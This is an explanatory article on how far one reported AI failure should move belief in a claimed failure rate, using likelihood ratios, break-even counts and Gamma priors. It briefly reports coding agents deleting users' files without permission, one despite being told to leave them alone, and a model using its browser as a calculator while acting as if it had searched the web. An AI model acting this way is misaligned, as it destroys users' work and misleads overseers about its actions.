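# How far one observed AI failure should move belief in a claimed failure rate when the number of trials is uncertain

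## A claimed failure rate and one reported failure

A failure rate is the probability that a system fails in a specified way in a single use. A developer of an AI system may state one as a safety claim, for instance that a coding assistant deletes files without permission at most once in a million sessions. If a user then reports such a deletion, statistical theory can determine how much the report should lower belief in the claim, provided a few numbers are known. The hardest of these to determine is usually the number of sessions from which the report was drawn.

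The worked example from here on is invented. A developer claims that its coding assistant deletes files without permission at most once in 1,000,000 sessions. A sceptic suspects that the true rate is nearer once in 10,000. One deletion comes to light. Similar failures do happen. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude of the University of Chicago asked the AI assistant Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered them from Dropbox. The article describes one failure but doesn't give the number of sessions in which Claude deleted no files without permission.

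### "Never" and "at most once in a million"

Suppose first that the developer had claimed the assistant never deletes files without permission. One actual deletion without permission would make that claim false by deduction. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, based his account of science on the fact that one observation can contradict a universal statement, although no number of observations can establish one. He conceded that a defender can always avoid the contradiction by adding a special assumption or quietly changing a definition, and he proposed rules of method to exclude such escapes. One example would be the developer arguing that the user had implicitly agreed to the deletion, if the developer thought of this only after the report.

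Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, quantifies the asymmetry with Laplace's sunrise problem. He compares the law that the sun rises every day with a hypothesis on which the daily chance of sunrise is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n sunrises without exception, the record is n + 1 times as probable under the law as under the other hypothesis. A single missed sunrise reduces the ratio to zero. Likewise, a million sessions without a deletion would favour the claim that the assistant never deletes by a factor of about a million, and one deletion would reduce that factor to zero. The competing hypothesis is rather weak, however, since most of the deletion rates it includes are absurdly high.

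The claim of at most one deletion in a million sessions, by contrast, can be true even when deletions occur. If the rate is exactly one in a million and people run ten million sessions, about ten deletions should occur. Popper stated the general difficulty: "Probability hypotheses do not rule out anything observable". Even if a coin lands heads on every observed toss, that does not contradict the hypothesis that it is fair, because a fair coin will occasionally produce such a run if people toss it often enough. Popper added that physicists nevertheless routinely discard probability hypotheses. He called this practical falsification and held that it rests on a decision to treat very improbable events as if the hypothesis prohibited them. He acknowledged that logic alone does not settle how improbable an event must be.

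The philosopher Elliott Sober goes further in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, denying that the deductive pattern has any probabilistic counterpart. An event that a theory makes improbable can happen without showing that the theory is probably false. Drawing the seven of hearts has probability 1/52 if the deck is normal and the draw is random, but it is no evidence against that hypothesis. An improbable event can even support the theory. In an example Sober borrows from the statistician Richard Royall, a valet fetches one of two urns. In one urn 2% of the balls are white, and in the other 0.0001% are. A white ball is an improbable draw from the 2% urn, but it is 20,000 times as probable from that urn as from the other, so drawing one is strong evidence for the 2% urn. Sober concludes that such an observation bears on a hypothesis only by comparison with another hypothesis.

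*Comment on Falsification* (2012), a blog post replying to Sober, argues that statistical claims can be falsified too, because otherwise scientists could hardly keep a critical attitude and would be free to prop up failing hypotheses with face-saving devices. That is a fair worry about a developer who can answer every incident with "we never said zero". But it doesn't justify concluding from one deletion alone that the claim is false. Anyone who rejects the claim because the deletion was too improbable has to work out how improbable it was, which depends on the number of sessions.

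### Trials and the denominator

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, defines the rate of harm as the number of harms observed (the numerator) divided by the number of opportunities for them to occur (the denominator). If reports of AI harms double in a year, he points out, systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting and reporting more harms, or deployment may have doubled. The count of harms alone is not enough to tell which.

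A trial is one use of the system in which a failure could be counted. In the running example, a trial is a session. The denominator is the number of trials behind a failure count, written n when it is known and N when it is uncertain. The choice of trial affects both the failure count and the rate. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who set an AI coding agent to work on eleven repair jobs and told it to leave his original files alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. In the last one, the agent followed folders that were really pointers to his live files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. If a trial is a session, that is one failure. If a trial is a repair job, it is one failure in eleven for this user. Someone who counted deleted files would have 48,218 failures. A claimed rate of "one in a million" is therefore meaningless until the system's developer says what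 counts as a trial, and failures must be counted in the same unit.

Santoro notes that a failure rate is fairly easy to calculate for autonomous vehicles, since crashes and miles driven are both observable. In health care, he finds at least three possible denominators: model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to an output, and patient encounters in which the system is active. Each gives a different rate for the same harms.

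### How many failures to expect

The claimed rate, p0, is the failure probability per trial that the developer asserts, here 1/1,000,000. The rival rate, p1, is a higher failure probability to compare it with, here 1/10,000. The claim "at most once in a million" covers every rate from zero up to p0. Using p0 itself favors the developer, because it makes at least one failure more probable than any lower rate would.

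The expected failures under the claim are the number of trials multiplied by the claimed rate, n × p0. For 100,000 sessions that is 0.1, and for a million it is 1. An expectation of 1 does not mean that exactly one deletion will occur. To get the probabilities of particular counts one needs a model, and the standard one is the binomial. It assumes that each trial fails with the same probability p and that the trials are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The probability of exactly k failures in n trials is then

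P(k failures) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k of the n trials fail. For a single failure C(n, 1) is just n: any one of the n sessions could be the bad one.

When n is large and p is small, a simpler formula, the Poisson approximation, gives almost the same result. It uses only the expected number of failures, λ = n × p:

P(k failures) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

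Take 100,000 sessions at the claimed rate. Then λ = 0.1, and the probability of exactly one deletion is e^(−0.1) × 0.1, or about 0.0905. The binomial formula gives the same figure to within about one part in a million. The probability of no deletion is e^(−0.1), about 0.905, which leaves 0.095 for one or more. The same calculation for other numbers of sessions, always with the claim exactly true, gives this:

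| Sessions (n) | Expected deletions (n × p0) | No deletion | Exactly one | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 95.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 99.995% |

If the developer's claimed rate is right, the chance of a deletion in 10,000 sessions is one in a hundred, but in three million sessions it would be surprising to see none.

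The Poisson formula still works when sessions have different probabilities of failure, as long as failures are rare and independent. An assistant that only answers questions about syntax is less dangerous than one that reorganises folders. λ is the sum of the individual probabilities, so only the average rate over the sessions people actually ran matters. Sober similarly notes that the share of suitable planets on which life arises is an average, and that particular planets may lie above or below it. The assumption of independence is more likely to fail. If a new release mishandles a certain kind of folder, as the agent in TechRadar's story did, many users may lose files in the same week. Deletions then come in clusters, and the count varies more than the formula implies.

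### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule describes how belief in a hypothesis should change when evidence arrives. Let C stand for the claimed rate, R for the rival rate and E for what has been observed. The rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence:

P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / P(E)

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

Here P(E | R) means the probability of the evidence if the rival rate is the true one. P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, is hard to work out but is the same in both lines, so dividing one line by the other removes it:

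P(R | E) / P(C | E) = [P(R) / P(C)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | C)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior is belief about the failure rate before taking the observation into account, and the posterior is belief afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under the rival rate than under the claimed rate. A ratio above 1 counts against the claim, and one below 1 counts in its favour. The ratio reflects Sober's comparative view of evidence, since a deletion that is improbable under the claim does not count against it if the deletion is even less probable under the rival.

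Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 19 on the rival rate, or a probability of 5% if the two rates are the only possibilities. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 moves the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. Evidence with a ratio of one tenth moves them to 1 to 190, or about half a per cent. One reported deletion can produce either kind of ratio, depending on the number of sessions. Unlike refutation, Bayesian updating can lower a theory's plausibility without eliminating it. According to Costa, an anomaly reduces a theory's plausibility in proportion to how improbable the theory made it, and falsification is the limiting case in which the plausibility goes to zero.

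### What the update needs

Applying the rule to the reported deletion requires a prior, and someone who has seen the developer's earlier claims hold up will have a different one from someone who has not. Costa repeats an old warning, known as Cromwell's rule, against giving any empirical hypothesis a prior of exactly 0 or 1, because no evidence could then change it.

One also needs a rival rate, and once in 10,000 is plausible. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that developers test their models on datasets many orders of magnitude smaller than deployment, so behaviour absent from testing can still appear in use. If the sceptic's rate of once in 10,000 were right, a test of 1,000 sessions would still show no deletion about 90% of the time. The paper proposes a method for extrapolating from small tests. When it forecast misuse risk at 90,000 samples from only 900, the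 forecast fell within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time, which is respectable for such a long extrapolation.

Calculating P(E | R) and P(E | C) also requires the number of trials. An outsider may know this number only roughly, but can instead use a range of possible counts if they can say how probable each one is.

The last requirement is to account for how the report arose. The formulas above give the probability that a deletion happens, but the evidence is a report of one, and failures that nobody notices or makes public produce no report. Some reports are also disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which sources of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent for wiping a finished season of a competition show from a production server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and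 attributed the loss to "the human factor", which, if correct, means the incident was not an AI failure.

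## What one failure in a known number of trials shows

Suppose the developer searches its logs and finds exactly one deletion without permission in n sessions, and suppose for now that this count is right. The binomial formula then gives the likelihood ratio directly. If the failure probability per trial is p, the probability of exactly one failure in n trials is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). Dividing this probability at the rival rate by the same probability at the claimed rate gives

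LR = (p1 / p0) × ((1 − p1) / (1 − p0))^(n − 1)

The leading n cancels, so the ratio is the same whether one knows which session went wrong or only that one did. Kager and Meester (2024), in *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities*, make the same point about coin tosses, where the exact sequence and the number of heads give the same ratio. The reason for ending the count doesn't affect the ratio either. Someone who counts sessions until the first deletion and reports it immediately has observed an event of probability p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), which gives the same ratio.

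For small rates 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), and for large n the difference between n and n − 1 hardly matters, so

LR ≈ (p1 / p0) × exp(−n × (p1 − p0))

In the running example p1/p0 is 100 and p1 − p0 is 0.000099, which makes the ratio about 100 × exp(−0.000099 × n).

### One failure against many successes

A deletion is 100 times as probable at the rival rate as at the claimed rate, so one deletion multiplies the ratio by 100, however many sessions there were. A session without a deletion has probability 0.9999 at the rival rate and 0.999999 at the claimed rate, so it is very weak evidence for the claim and multiplies the ratio by about 0.9999. A hundred such sessions lower the ratio by about 1%, ten thousand lower it to 37% of its starting value, and a hundred thousand lower it by a factor of about 20,000.

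| Sessions (n) | Chance of exactly one deletion at the claimed rate | The same at the rival rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 9.0% | 91 |
| 10,000 | 0.99% | 36.8% | 37 |
| 20,000 | 2.0% | 27.1% | 14 |
| 46,500 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 9.0% | 0.045% | 0.005 |

At the sceptic's rate, we would expect one deletion in 10,000 sessions, and the logs contain one. In 100,000 sessions we would expect ten. A single deletion would then be mildly surprising if the developer is right, but far more surprising if the sceptic is right, because about nine expected deletions are missing. The ratio of 0.005 means the observation favours the developer's claim by about 200 to 1.

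Reading the ratio as a measure of strength means accepting what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the law of likelihood, which is the starting point of Zhang's *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009). Royall proposed calling the evidence fairly strong when the ratio is above 8 and strong when it is above 32. *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* (Pawel, Ly and Wagenmakers, 2022) lists the older scale of the statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which 10 to 30 is strong, 30 to 100 very strong and anything higher decisive. One deletion in 10,000 sessions gives a ratio above 32, while one in 20,000 gives a ratio between 8 and 32. These labels are conventions and don't determine what to believe. Someone who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the claim would still favour it after a ratio of 37 against it.

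An honest developer would rarely face a ratio that high by bad luck. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017), a paper on clinical trial design, shows that at a fixed sample size, the chance of evidence of strength k against a true hypothesis is at most 1/k. The outcomes that are at least k times as probable under the rival as under the claim have a total probability of at most 1 under the rival, so their total under the claim is at most 1/k. For a ratio of 37, the limit is 2.7%. The actual chance is lower, because an assistant that fails exactly once in a million sessions has a 1% chance of at least one deletion in 10,000. Among a hundred honest developers who each ran that many sessions, about one would be expected to face a ratio of 37 or more.

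### The break-even count

At some number of sessions the push from the one failure and the accumulated push from the successes are equal. To find it, set the approximate ratio to 1 and take logarithms:

ln(p1 / p0) = n × (p1 − p0), so n = ln(p1 / p0) / (p1 − p0)

In the running example this is 4.605 / 0.000099, or about 46,500 sessions. With fewer sessions, one deletion counts against the claim relative to this rival, and with more it counts in the claim's favour. At 46,500 sessions one deletion favours neither rate, even though the chance of any deletion is only about 4.5% if the developer is right. At the sceptic's rate, the expected number is between four and five, and exactly one is just as improbable.

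Costa notes that evidence which multiplies on the ordinary scale adds on a logarithmic one. In natural logarithms, each deletion adds 4.605 to the score against the claim and each clean session subtracts 0.000099. The order of the sessions does not matter. A deletion in the first thousand sessions yields a ratio of 91, but if the next 99,000 sessions are clean, the ratio falls to 0.005, the same as if the deletion had come last. A second deletion would add another 4.605 and double the break-even count to about 93,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports an effect in the same direction in a more elaborate model of road tests for autonomous vehicles, where each further failure considerably raises the amount of testing needed for a given level of confidence.

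Engineers use such a running score to decide when to stop testing. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes such a test for AI agents, whose results vary from run to run. It compares a pass rate of at least 90% with one of at most 80%. A pass lowers the score by 0.118 and a failure raises it by 0.693, so about six passes make up for one failure, compared with 46,500 in the running example. The tester stops when the score crosses an upper or lower limit, set by the error rates the tester will tolerate. With a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound agent and a 10% chance of wrongly passing a worse one, the method needs about 52 trials on average if the agent passes 90% of the time and about 34 if it passes 80%, while a test of fixed length needs 109.

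With the same limits, the test of the coding assistant would end in the sceptic's favour if a deletion occurred within about the first 17,300 sessions, and in the developer's favour after about 22,700 sessions without one. If the first deletion came between those two points, the tester would have to continue.

A developer who finds the deletion will normally repair the fault and may want to restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, for safety-critical software, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes on the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. In the running example, suppose the deletion came in the 10,000th session and 36,500 clean sessions followed the repair. On the full record the ratio is 1, so the evidence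 is neutral. On the restarted record it is 0.027, or 37 to 1 in favour of the claim, because the restart discards the first 10,000 sessions, including the deletion.

In this comparison of two fixed rates, however, keeping the record is the stricter policy only if the failure came before the break-even count. A developer whose first deletion came in session 100,000 would benefit from keeping the record. The repair may also have worked, in which case the earlier sessions came from a system that no longer exists.

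### The verdict depends on the rival

So far the sceptic's rate has been once in 10,000. The logs don't establish that figure, and a different one can reverse the conclusion. The table gives the likelihood ratio for one deletion against the claimed rate of once in a million, for four rival rates.

| Rival rate (p1) | 1,000 sessions | 10,000 sessions | 100,000 sessions | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
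| 1 in 1,000 | 368 | 0.05 | practically 0 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 37 | 0.005 | 46,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 256,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 693,000 |

In the 100,000-session column, a developer who compares the claim with a rate of 1 in 10,000 can correctly report that the deletion supports the claim by 200 to 1, while a critic who compares it with 1 in 100,000 can correctly report that the same deletion counts against it by 4 to 1. At the higher rate, about 10 deletions would be expected, so seeing only one is much less likely than it is under the claim. At the lower rate, one deletion would be expected, so seeing exactly one is more likely than it is under the claim.

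A very high rival rate is therefore a convenient comparison for a developer with many clean sessions, but rejecting it shows only that the system isn't that bad. A rival rate close to the claimed one is harder to reject, but a single failure can't favor it by much. If the rival rate is twice the claimed rate, the likelihood ratio never exceeds 2, however early the failure comes.

Which rival rate is worth considering depends on what the developer could have missed and on what rate would change someone's decision. Small pre-release tests are a poor guide to what the developer could have missed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in the range where running the model many times and counting takes too much computation. That range includes a claim of 1 in a million and a rival of 1 in 100,000, which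 is ten times worse. The developer's own testing may therefore have ruled out a rate of 1 in 1,000 without ruling out the rival that does best in the 100,000-session column. A company that would withdraw the assistant if it deleted files once in 50,000 sessions can choose that rate as the rival before any incident occurs.

### The strongest case any single rival can make

One way to avoid choosing a rival rate is to find the one that makes the ratio largest. In the approximate formula, the logarithm of the ratio depends on p1 through ln(p1) − n × p1. The slope of this expression is 1/p1 − n, which is positive when p1 is below 1/n and negative when it is above, so the ratio is largest at p1 = 1/n. The exact binomial formula gives the same answer, which is the number of observed failures divided by the number of trials. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and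 colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assessed an automated driving system for motorway traffic jams, gives this fraction as the basic estimate of a component's failure probability. It warns against careless use because the estimate ignores how uncertain the rate still is.

Putting p1 = 1/n into the likelihood ratio gives its maximum:

maximum LR = exp(n × p0 − 1) / (n × p0)

The largest possible likelihood ratio against the claim depends only on n × p0, the number of failures expected under the claim. When that number is small, the largest ratio is roughly 0.37 divided by it. The 0.37 is the probability of exactly one failure at a rate of 1/n, the rival rate that best fits the result. It is well below 1 because that rate often produces no failures or several.

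| Sessions | Expected deletions under the claim | Best rival rate | Maximum likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 37 |
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 1 in 50,000 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 |
| 500,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Pawel and colleagues list several scales, including one by the statistician Ronald Fisher that compares a hypothesis with the best-fitting value. Fisher called a hypothesis open to grave suspicion if the best-fitting value made the data more than 15 times as probable. One deletion in fewer than about 25,000 sessions puts the claim in that category. With 100,000 sessions the claim rates as fair on Fisher's scale, and with 500,000 it rates as good.

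The maximum is most useful as an upper limit on the evidence against the claim. If the assistant is known to have run 500,000 sessions, no single rate makes the deletion more than about 1.2 times as probable as the claimed rate does. The incident therefore doesn't refute the claim, whichever rival rate a critic proposes. A rival hypothesis that spreads its probability over many rates can't exceed this limit, because its ratio is an average of the ratios for those rates. At a million sessions, the best-fitting rate is the claimed rate itself, because the claim implies one expected deletion. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such rare events are almost impossible to observe in testing but will occur in deployment.

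The maximum is a much more doubtful measure of how strong the evidence is. Suppose the assistant deletes files in the first session anyone ever runs. The best rival is then a system that deletes files every time, and the exact ratio against the claim is a million, but few people would take that rival seriously. Sober's card example shows the same problem. Drawing the seven of hearts is 52 times as probable from a deck made up entirely of that card as from a normal deck, but the draw is no reason to suspect the dealer. Kager and Meester object more generally that picking the alternative after the event to maximise the ratio biases the comparison against the original hypothesis, and that the alternative picked may be one nobody would have found reasonable. The guarantee that misleading evidence of strength k has a chance of at most 1/k doesn't automatically apply to the maximum, because its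 proof needs a rival that stays the same for every possible outcome.

Zhang defends using the maximum. The claim covers every rate up to p0, and a critic who doubts it asserts the range above, so he argues for comparing the rates that make the result most probable within each range. He applies this to an example of Royall's in which 9 of 17 patients responded to a new treatment, against a response rate of about 20% for the standard one. The best rate above 20% makes that result 91 times as probable as the best rate at or below 20%. Royall preferred to compare selected pairs of rates, but Zhang replies that choosing the pairs is subjective and may leave the original question open. The statistician Jeffrey Blume objects that there is no unique way to reduce a range to one number, and that one could as well average over it. Averaging needs weights from outside the data, as Zhang replies, but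 some outside judgement seems to be what is missing in the case of the assistant that fails in its first session.

Zhang's method does settle cases with more than a million sessions. If one deletion occurs in ten million sessions, the best-fitting rate is 1 in ten million, which is within the claimed range. That rate makes the observation at least about 810 times as probable as any rate above 1 in a million does, so the incident is strong evidence for the claim. At exactly a million sessions, the claimed rate again fits best, but the evidence is far weaker. A rate of 2 in a million makes the one deletion 74% as probable as the claimed rate does. As Patriota (2015) stresses in *A measure of evidence based on the likelihood-ratio statistics*, data that contain no evidence against a hypothesis don't necessarily contain much against its opposite.

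One can list all the rates whose likelihood is within some factor of the highest, which Zhang calls a support set, instead of naming a single best rate. For one failure in n sessions and a factor of 8, the set runs from about 0.048/n to 4.6/n. With 10,000 sessions, that is about 1 in 207,000 to 1 in 2,170, which excludes the claimed 1 in a million. With 100,000 sessions, it is about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 21,700, which includes the claim and the rival rate of 1 in 100,000 but excludes the sceptic's original 1 in 10,000. One incident leaves a wide range of rates, since the ends of the set differ by a factor of almost 100.

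Counting standard deviations, a common way to judge how surprising a result is, greatly overstates the evidence here. At the claimed rate, the number of deletions in 10,000 sessions has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so one deletion lies 9.9 standard deviations above the mean, well past the five at which particle physicists announce a discovery. Kager and Meester derive an approximation in which the likelihood ratio for the best rival rate is e^(u²/2) when a result lies u standard deviations from the mean. For 9.9 standard deviations, this gives more than 10^21, but the true maximum is 37. They warn that extreme rates may require a very large sample before the approximation holds. It fails here because the distribution of a count that is nearly always zero is nothing like a bell curve.

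### Conditions on the calculation

The likelihood ratio depends on the binomial model's assumptions that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate. The calculation would be wrong if the rate changed partway through, for example because a new release doubled it. It would also be wrong if deletions came in clusters, which leave long stretches without failures even when the average rate is high. The clean sessions would then be weaker evidence for the claim than the formula implies.

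The calculation also assumes that the developer has seen every failure. At 100,000 sessions, almost all the evidence for the claim comes from the 99,999 sessions logged as clean. If two of them contained unnoticed deletions, the true count would be three failures, and the likelihood ratio would change from 200 to 1 for the claim to about 50 to 1 against it.

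## How the prior and earlier test evidence change the update

One deletion in 10,000 sessions is about 37.2 times as probable at the sceptic's rate of once in 10,000 as at the claimed rate of once in a million. Bayes' rule multiplies a customer's prior odds by this ratio to update her belief. If she is 90% confident in the claim and gives the remaining 10% to the sceptic's rate, her odds start at 9 to 1 for the claim. The deletion changes them to 9 to 37.2, so her confidence falls to about 19%. If she starts at 99%, her odds end at 99 to 37.2 and she is still about 73% confident.

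| Confidence in the claim before | After one deletion in 1,000 sessions | After one in 10,000 | After one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 19% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 52% | 73% | 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 92% | 96% | over 99.99% |

After one failure in 10,000 sessions, anyone who had given the claim less than about a 97% chance would now think it more likely false than true. After one failure in 100,000 sessions, even someone who had given it only a 10% chance would be nearly sure it is true.

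That near-certainty comes from allowing only two rates. Suppose the first customer splits her remaining 10% evenly between rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. One deletion in 100,000 sessions practically rules out one in 10,000, but it favours one in 100,000 over the claimed rate by a factor of 4.1. Her confidence in the claim then falls from 90% to 82%, whereas it rose to 99.9% in the two-rate calculation. Leaving out the rates between the claim and the sceptic's figure can therefore reverse the direction of the update.

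### Spreading belief over every rate

A more realistic prior covers all possible rates at once. For rare failures the convenient choice is the Gamma distribution. Gamma(a, b) gives each rate p a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × e^(−b × p)

and its mean is a/b. One can think of a and b as an imaginary earlier record of a failures in b trials, although a need not be a whole number. A large a makes the distribution narrow around its mean, and a small a makes it wide.

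The Poisson formula makes the probability of exactly one failure in n trials proportional to p × e^(−n × p). Multiplying the prior by this gives a density proportional to p^a × e^(−(b + n) × p), which is Gamma(a + 1, b + n). So each failure adds 1 to a, and each trial adds 1 to b. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) uses this rule for software that runs continuously and the Beta distribution for software that acts on separate occasions. With the Beta distribution, r failures in n trials turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + r, b + n − r). At rates as low as one in a million, the two rules give practically the same answers.

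The mean of the distribution is the natural single estimate of the rate. After one failure in n trials it becomes

(a + 1) / (b + n) = (a / b) × (1 + 1/a) × b / (b + n)

The failure multiplies the estimate by 1 + 1/a, and the trials multiply it by b/(b + n). The estimate rises when (a + 1)/(b + n) > a/b, which simplifies to n < b/a. Since the prior mean is a/b, one failure raises the estimate only if the number of trials is smaller than 1 divided by the prior mean. A Beta prior, whose mean is a/(a + b), gives the same rule.

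Someone whose prior mean is one in a million will raise the estimate if the deletion came from fewer than a million sessions and lower it if it came from more, because the new mean is an average of the old mean, weighted by b, and the observed frequency 1/n, weighted by n. When the claim was compared only with the sceptic's rate, the break-even count was 46,500. It is much higher with a continuous prior because that prior also includes rates slightly above the claim, and one deletion in 100,000 sessions supports those rates.

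The value of a largely determines the size of the change but does not affect its direction. The table gives the factor by which one deletion multiplies a prior mean of one in a million.

| a | b | 10,000 sessions | 100,000 sessions | 1,000,000 sessions | 10,000,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.18 |
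| 10 | 10,000,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.55 |

The rule concerns the mean, which matters to someone estimating how many files users will lose. Confidence that the rate is at most one in a million can move differently. With a = 0.5, that confidence is 68% before the deletion and falls to 20% after one deletion in 10,000 sessions. One deletion in a million sessions leaves the mean unchanged but still lowers the confidence to 61%, because the prior put a lot of its weight on rates very close to zero, and a deletion makes those rates implausible. With a = 10, one deletion in 10,000 sessions lowers the confidence only from 54% to 42%.

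### What could justify a tight prior

If a developer announces a prior with a = 10, a single incident will barely change belief in the claimed failure rate. That prior is equivalent to an imaginary record of ten failures in ten million sessions, and it's fair to ask what evidence justifies a record of that size.

Tests without a failure can't make the developer's prior tight. Suppose the developer starts with almost no opinion, using the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½). After N clean tests the mean is ½ divided by N + 1, so 500,000 clean sessions bring it to one in a million. That is the a = 0.5 row of the table, where a deletion in the next 10,000 sessions nearly triples the estimate. More clean sessions would lower the estimate further, but they add only to b. Because a stays at 0.5, an early deletion would still roughly triple the estimate. To make the prior tight, the developer needs either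 observed failures or a reason from outside the count, such as a demonstrated ability to forecast failure rates.

OpenAI has tested how well it can forecast a model's failure rates before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last release, GPT-5.4, the team froze its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although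 it had improved the method after the model was public.

The forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the realised rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later measured 35.2, which is 21 times as many. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer forecast. Over all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change, though they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate moved by a factor of 1.5 or more. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated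 environment and the real one. They estimate, with hindsight, that without those differences the worst GPT-5.4 error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This record doesn't support a = 10. A Gamma prior with that shape puts about 79% of its weight within a factor of 1.5 of its mean, but only about half of OpenAI's forecasts came that close. Even the wide prior with a = 0.5 gives only about a one in 200,000 chance of a rate at least 21 times the mean, yet the study's 60 combinations of category and release include a miss of that size.

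A better prior would allow for the forecast being wrong. Suppose a developer puts 59/60 of the weight on the tight prior, with a = 10 and a mean of one in a million, and 1/60 on a rate 21 times higher. One deletion in 10,000 sessions then raises the weight on the higher rate from under 2% to about 23%, and the mean estimate grows by a factor of 4.2, compared with a tenth under the tight prior alone. The 1/60 weight rests on a single miss and could easily be off, but almost any such allowance makes an early deletion matter again.

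All of this concerns failures far more common than one in a million. OpenAI says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. With about 700,000 sampled responses, Williams and colleagues could rule out kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track only if they were more frequent than about one in 35,000, and only by assuming that their audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times. The coding assistant's claim is even harder to test if a session contains many messages. At 20 messages a session, one deletion in a million sessions is one in 20 million messages.

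### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Several methods published in 2026 try to get around this limit by making rare failures common in testing and then correcting for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The researchers also show why taking only a few samples per request is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took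 only its most probable reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compute how safety training changed a model's word probabilities and push those probabilities in the opposite direction until the failure becomes frequent. They measure the failure rate and the slope of its logarithm at that point, then extrapolate back to the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. A Gamma prior with a = 3 puts a similar share of its weight, about 91%, within a factor of three of its mean. If that prior has a mean of one in a million, one deletion in 10,000 sessions raises the estimate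 by a third. The method would justify a moderately tight prior if it worked equally well at one in a million.

Extrapolation works only if the slope measured where failures are common still holds where they are rare, which is a strong assumption. The method also requires full access to both versions of the model. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights and a reliable automated judge of harm.

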